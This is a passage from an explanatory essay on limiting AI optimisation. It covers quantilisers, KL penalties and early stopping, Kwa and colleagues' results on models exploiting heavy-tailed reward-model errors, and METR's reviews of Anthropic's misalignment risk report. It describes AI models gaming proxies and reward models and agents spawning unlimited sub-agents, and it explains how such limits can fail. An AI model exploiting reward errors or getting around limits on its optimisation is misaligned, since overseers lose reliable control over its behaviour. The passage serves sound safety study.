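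Best-of-n selection has a similar bound. Selecting the best of ten answers cannot make any answer more than ten times as likely, because each has only ten chances to appear. At the junction, the best of ten draws would be a crash 9.6% of the time. Developers could test this bound on a real model. If the model cheats in one of every 1,000 ordinary answers, selecting the best of 20 should produce cheating at most once in 50 selections.

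### When the bound gives little protection

If ordinary behaviour is already risky, multiplying the risk by ten may be intolerable. If the human operators had crashed the trains 10% of the time, a quantiliser with *q* at one tenth could crash them every time. A similar problem could arise with AI agents that write software. People who worry about powerful optimisers might want a quantiliser to avoid launching large teams of other agents. But developers now routinely launch such teams, so a description of ordinary behaviour would include doing so, and a limit on the first agent wouldn't limit the agents it launched.

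The danger can also build up over a series of choices. If a disaster requires six steps in a row, each with an ordinary probability of one in ten, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately from the top tenth could make every step certain, and so make the disaster certain. If it chose among complete six-step plans instead, the probability could rise to at most one in 100,000. But the designers would then need a reliable description of how people ordinarily behave over the whole plan, which is much harder to get for a year of work than for a single decision.

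The bound also assumes that the effects missing from the proxy are all costs. Suppose half of a company's ordinary decisions do $1 million of unrecorded harm each and the other half do $1 million of unrecorded good. These effects average to zero, but a quantiliser with *q* at one half might keep only the harmful decisions, for an average loss of $1 million.

*When to use quantilization* shows that if unrecorded effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of ordinary behaviour carries a guarantee. According to the post, this is the most suitable assumption for a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions could have complicated long-term effects. Taylor's assumption might suit narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and people already avoid most of the serious hidden harms. Even then, imitation may be better. Halving *q* can double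 the hidden harm, which isn't worth it if the best-scoring actions are only slightly better than the rest.

Finally, ordinary behaviour can change in response to the selection. A comment on the post considers a school that hires at random from the teachers whose pupils get the best test results. This works if only a few teachers have inflated their results. But if teachers find out about the rule and all start teaching to the test, the school is selecting from a different population, and its old estimate of the hidden harm no longer applies.

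### A little pressure is better than none

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues about how much information a safe goal must contain applies to an agent that pursues its goal completely. They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, about agents under limited pressure. The agent in this theorem chooses its behaviour to make the following as large as possible:

λ × average proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting behaviour

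The number λ (lambda) is the optimisation pressure. When it is small, the penalty for straying from the starting behaviour outweighs the extra reward. The solution is the Boltzmann optimiser with *k* equal to λ, so at the junction this kind of limit works best when λ is near 9.

The starting behaviour is the best that an agent can do on average with no information about its surroundings or about what people want. Several policies may be equally good by this standard. Marklund and colleagues proved that if there is any chance that these policies really differ in value, then some proxy and some λ above zero do better on average than the starting behaviour. The proxy must contain some information about people's values, however little. A proxy can therefore be useful when an agent pursues it in moderation, even if pursuing it completely would lead to catastrophe.

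The junction helps to explain why. Very light pressure moves a little probability towards higher-scoring outcomes, which helps if those outcomes also tend to be better for people. They do at the junction, because going straight scores higher and is better for people than either slow outcome, and the crash is too rare to reverse the pattern. If the crash started with a probability above 19%, with the other outcomes sharing the rest equally, the correlation between score and benefit to people would be negative, and very light pressure would make things worse.

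The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. Developers can't use it to determine whether their own proxy is suitable, how large λ should be or how much they would gain. In the experiment with legal questions, where the proxy had almost no correlation with accuracy, there was very little early improvement for a limit on optimisation to preserve.

### The penalty for straying

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they often keep it close to ordinary behaviour, as a quantiliser does, but by a different method. They subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model's answers and those of the *base model*, the version they started from. The reward model learned from answers like the base model's, so its scores are more likely to be reliable for similar answers.

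A quantiliser limits how much more likely each action can become. The KL divergence is an average, so a model can make a very rare answer far more likely while barely raising the divergence, provided the answer remains fairly rare. Suppose a model raises the probability of one answer from one in a billion to one in 1,000 and otherwise behaves normally. That answer is now a million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. A quantiliser with *q* at one tenth has a KL divergence of 2.3, although it makes no answer more than ten times as likely.

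Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail to stop a model from exploiting the reward model's errors when those errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that, for large *x*, the chance that an ordinary answer scores above *x* is one in *x* squared, and that all these extreme scores are errors. Scores above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. If the model instead produces them once in 10,000 answers, its average score rises by at least 100, while the KL divergence is only 0.0017. It could get the same increase by producing scores above a billion once in ten million answers, with a KL divergence of about 0.000002.

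However small the permitted KL divergence, some policy achieves an average score as high as you like. Nearly all of its answers are the same as the base model's, so if true value has a light tail, the policy provides almost no more of it than the base model does. By contrast, the quantiliser with *q* at one tenth could raise the frequency of scores above a million from one in a trillion to at most ten in a trillion.

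Training needn't find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence would grow along with the score. They are less optimistic if developers hold the divergence at a fixed level. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Once exploitation provides most of the score, the model loses little by letting quality return to the base model's level, which leaves more of the permitted divergence for exploitation. Kwa and colleagues expect the true value to end up close to where it started, though this part of their argument is informal.

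In practice, they didn't find an exploit that raised the score a lot with little KL divergence. The best string their search found for one reward model was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, more than selecting the best of 60,000 answers would, and would raise the average score by only two or three hundredths of a point. This fits their other evidence that the reward models they tested had light tails.

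Kwa and colleagues proved that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true value, true value grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. In this most favourable case, a strict limit on optimisation would only make the model less useful.

*Early stopping* means ending training before the model has learned to exploit the proxy's flaws. In the 2022 experiment with reward models, where the true score rose and then fell, stopping at the peak would have kept the gains and avoided the later losses. Marklund and colleagues suggest that early stopping and the penalty both restrict how much an agent learns about its environment. But the number of training steps doesn't limit how much more likely any particular action becomes, so early stopping has no equivalent of the quantiliser's bound. Developers would also need some measure of the true objective to know when to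 stop.

Cross and colleagues conclude from their theorems about catastrophic goals that developers should build limits such as quantilisation into AI systems instead of relying only on training and testing before release. That is reasonable for an agent with the kind of goal they describe. But developers would have to build an agent that chooses in a particular way, and they can't be sure that a trained network's choices would follow that rule.

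### What a limit costs

A limited system is less useful, especially for tasks that people can't already do. Suppose one in a billion of the research plans biologists might ordinarily write would lead to a cure for some cancer. To find one reliably, a quantiliser would need *q* to be about a billionth, even if its proxy ranked those plans above all others. The bound would then allow about a billion times the expected harm of ordinary research. The guarantee is therefore strongest when people need something only a little better than usual.

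Systems that imitate people have a similar limitation. *When to use quantilization* suggests that these systems might think much faster than humans but not much better. Marklund and colleagues also accept that restricting a system's capabilities limits the value it can produce, and they call finding a way around this an important open problem.

Competition makes it harder for a company to accept a lower score. If several companies sold agents to run the junction and buyers judged them by the faulty score, buyers would prefer the agent that always crashes the trains, which gets a perfect 1, to the one with *q* at one third, which averages 0.90. Buyers would soon notice crashes, but they might not notice harm that takes years to appear or that falls on other people. A company that limits its agent also bears the full loss in sales, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers.

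*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's reply to a critic who complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. Amodei argued more broadly that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry by setting an example, and that this is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. On this view, a developer that holds back too much loses influence over the others. Competition still allows some restraint, since Amodei listed several safety measures that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal commercially. Mowshowitz's summary of these includes a delay to its Mythos model.

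### A limit that nobody chose

Present AI systems may instead be fairly safe because they aren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

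In October, METR published its assessment of this case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an expert judgement about the company's argument, not an independent test of the models.

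This judgement fits the idea that a faulty goal is less dangerous in a weaker system, but it doesn't show that the models have faulty goals. The protection it describes comes from the models' lack of ability, so it disappears as they improve, and developers are working hard to improve them. A quantiliser, by contrast, would keep its limit even if it became better at predicting the results of its actions, as long as the description of ordinary behaviour stayed the same.

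In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Earlier that month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI systems that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.
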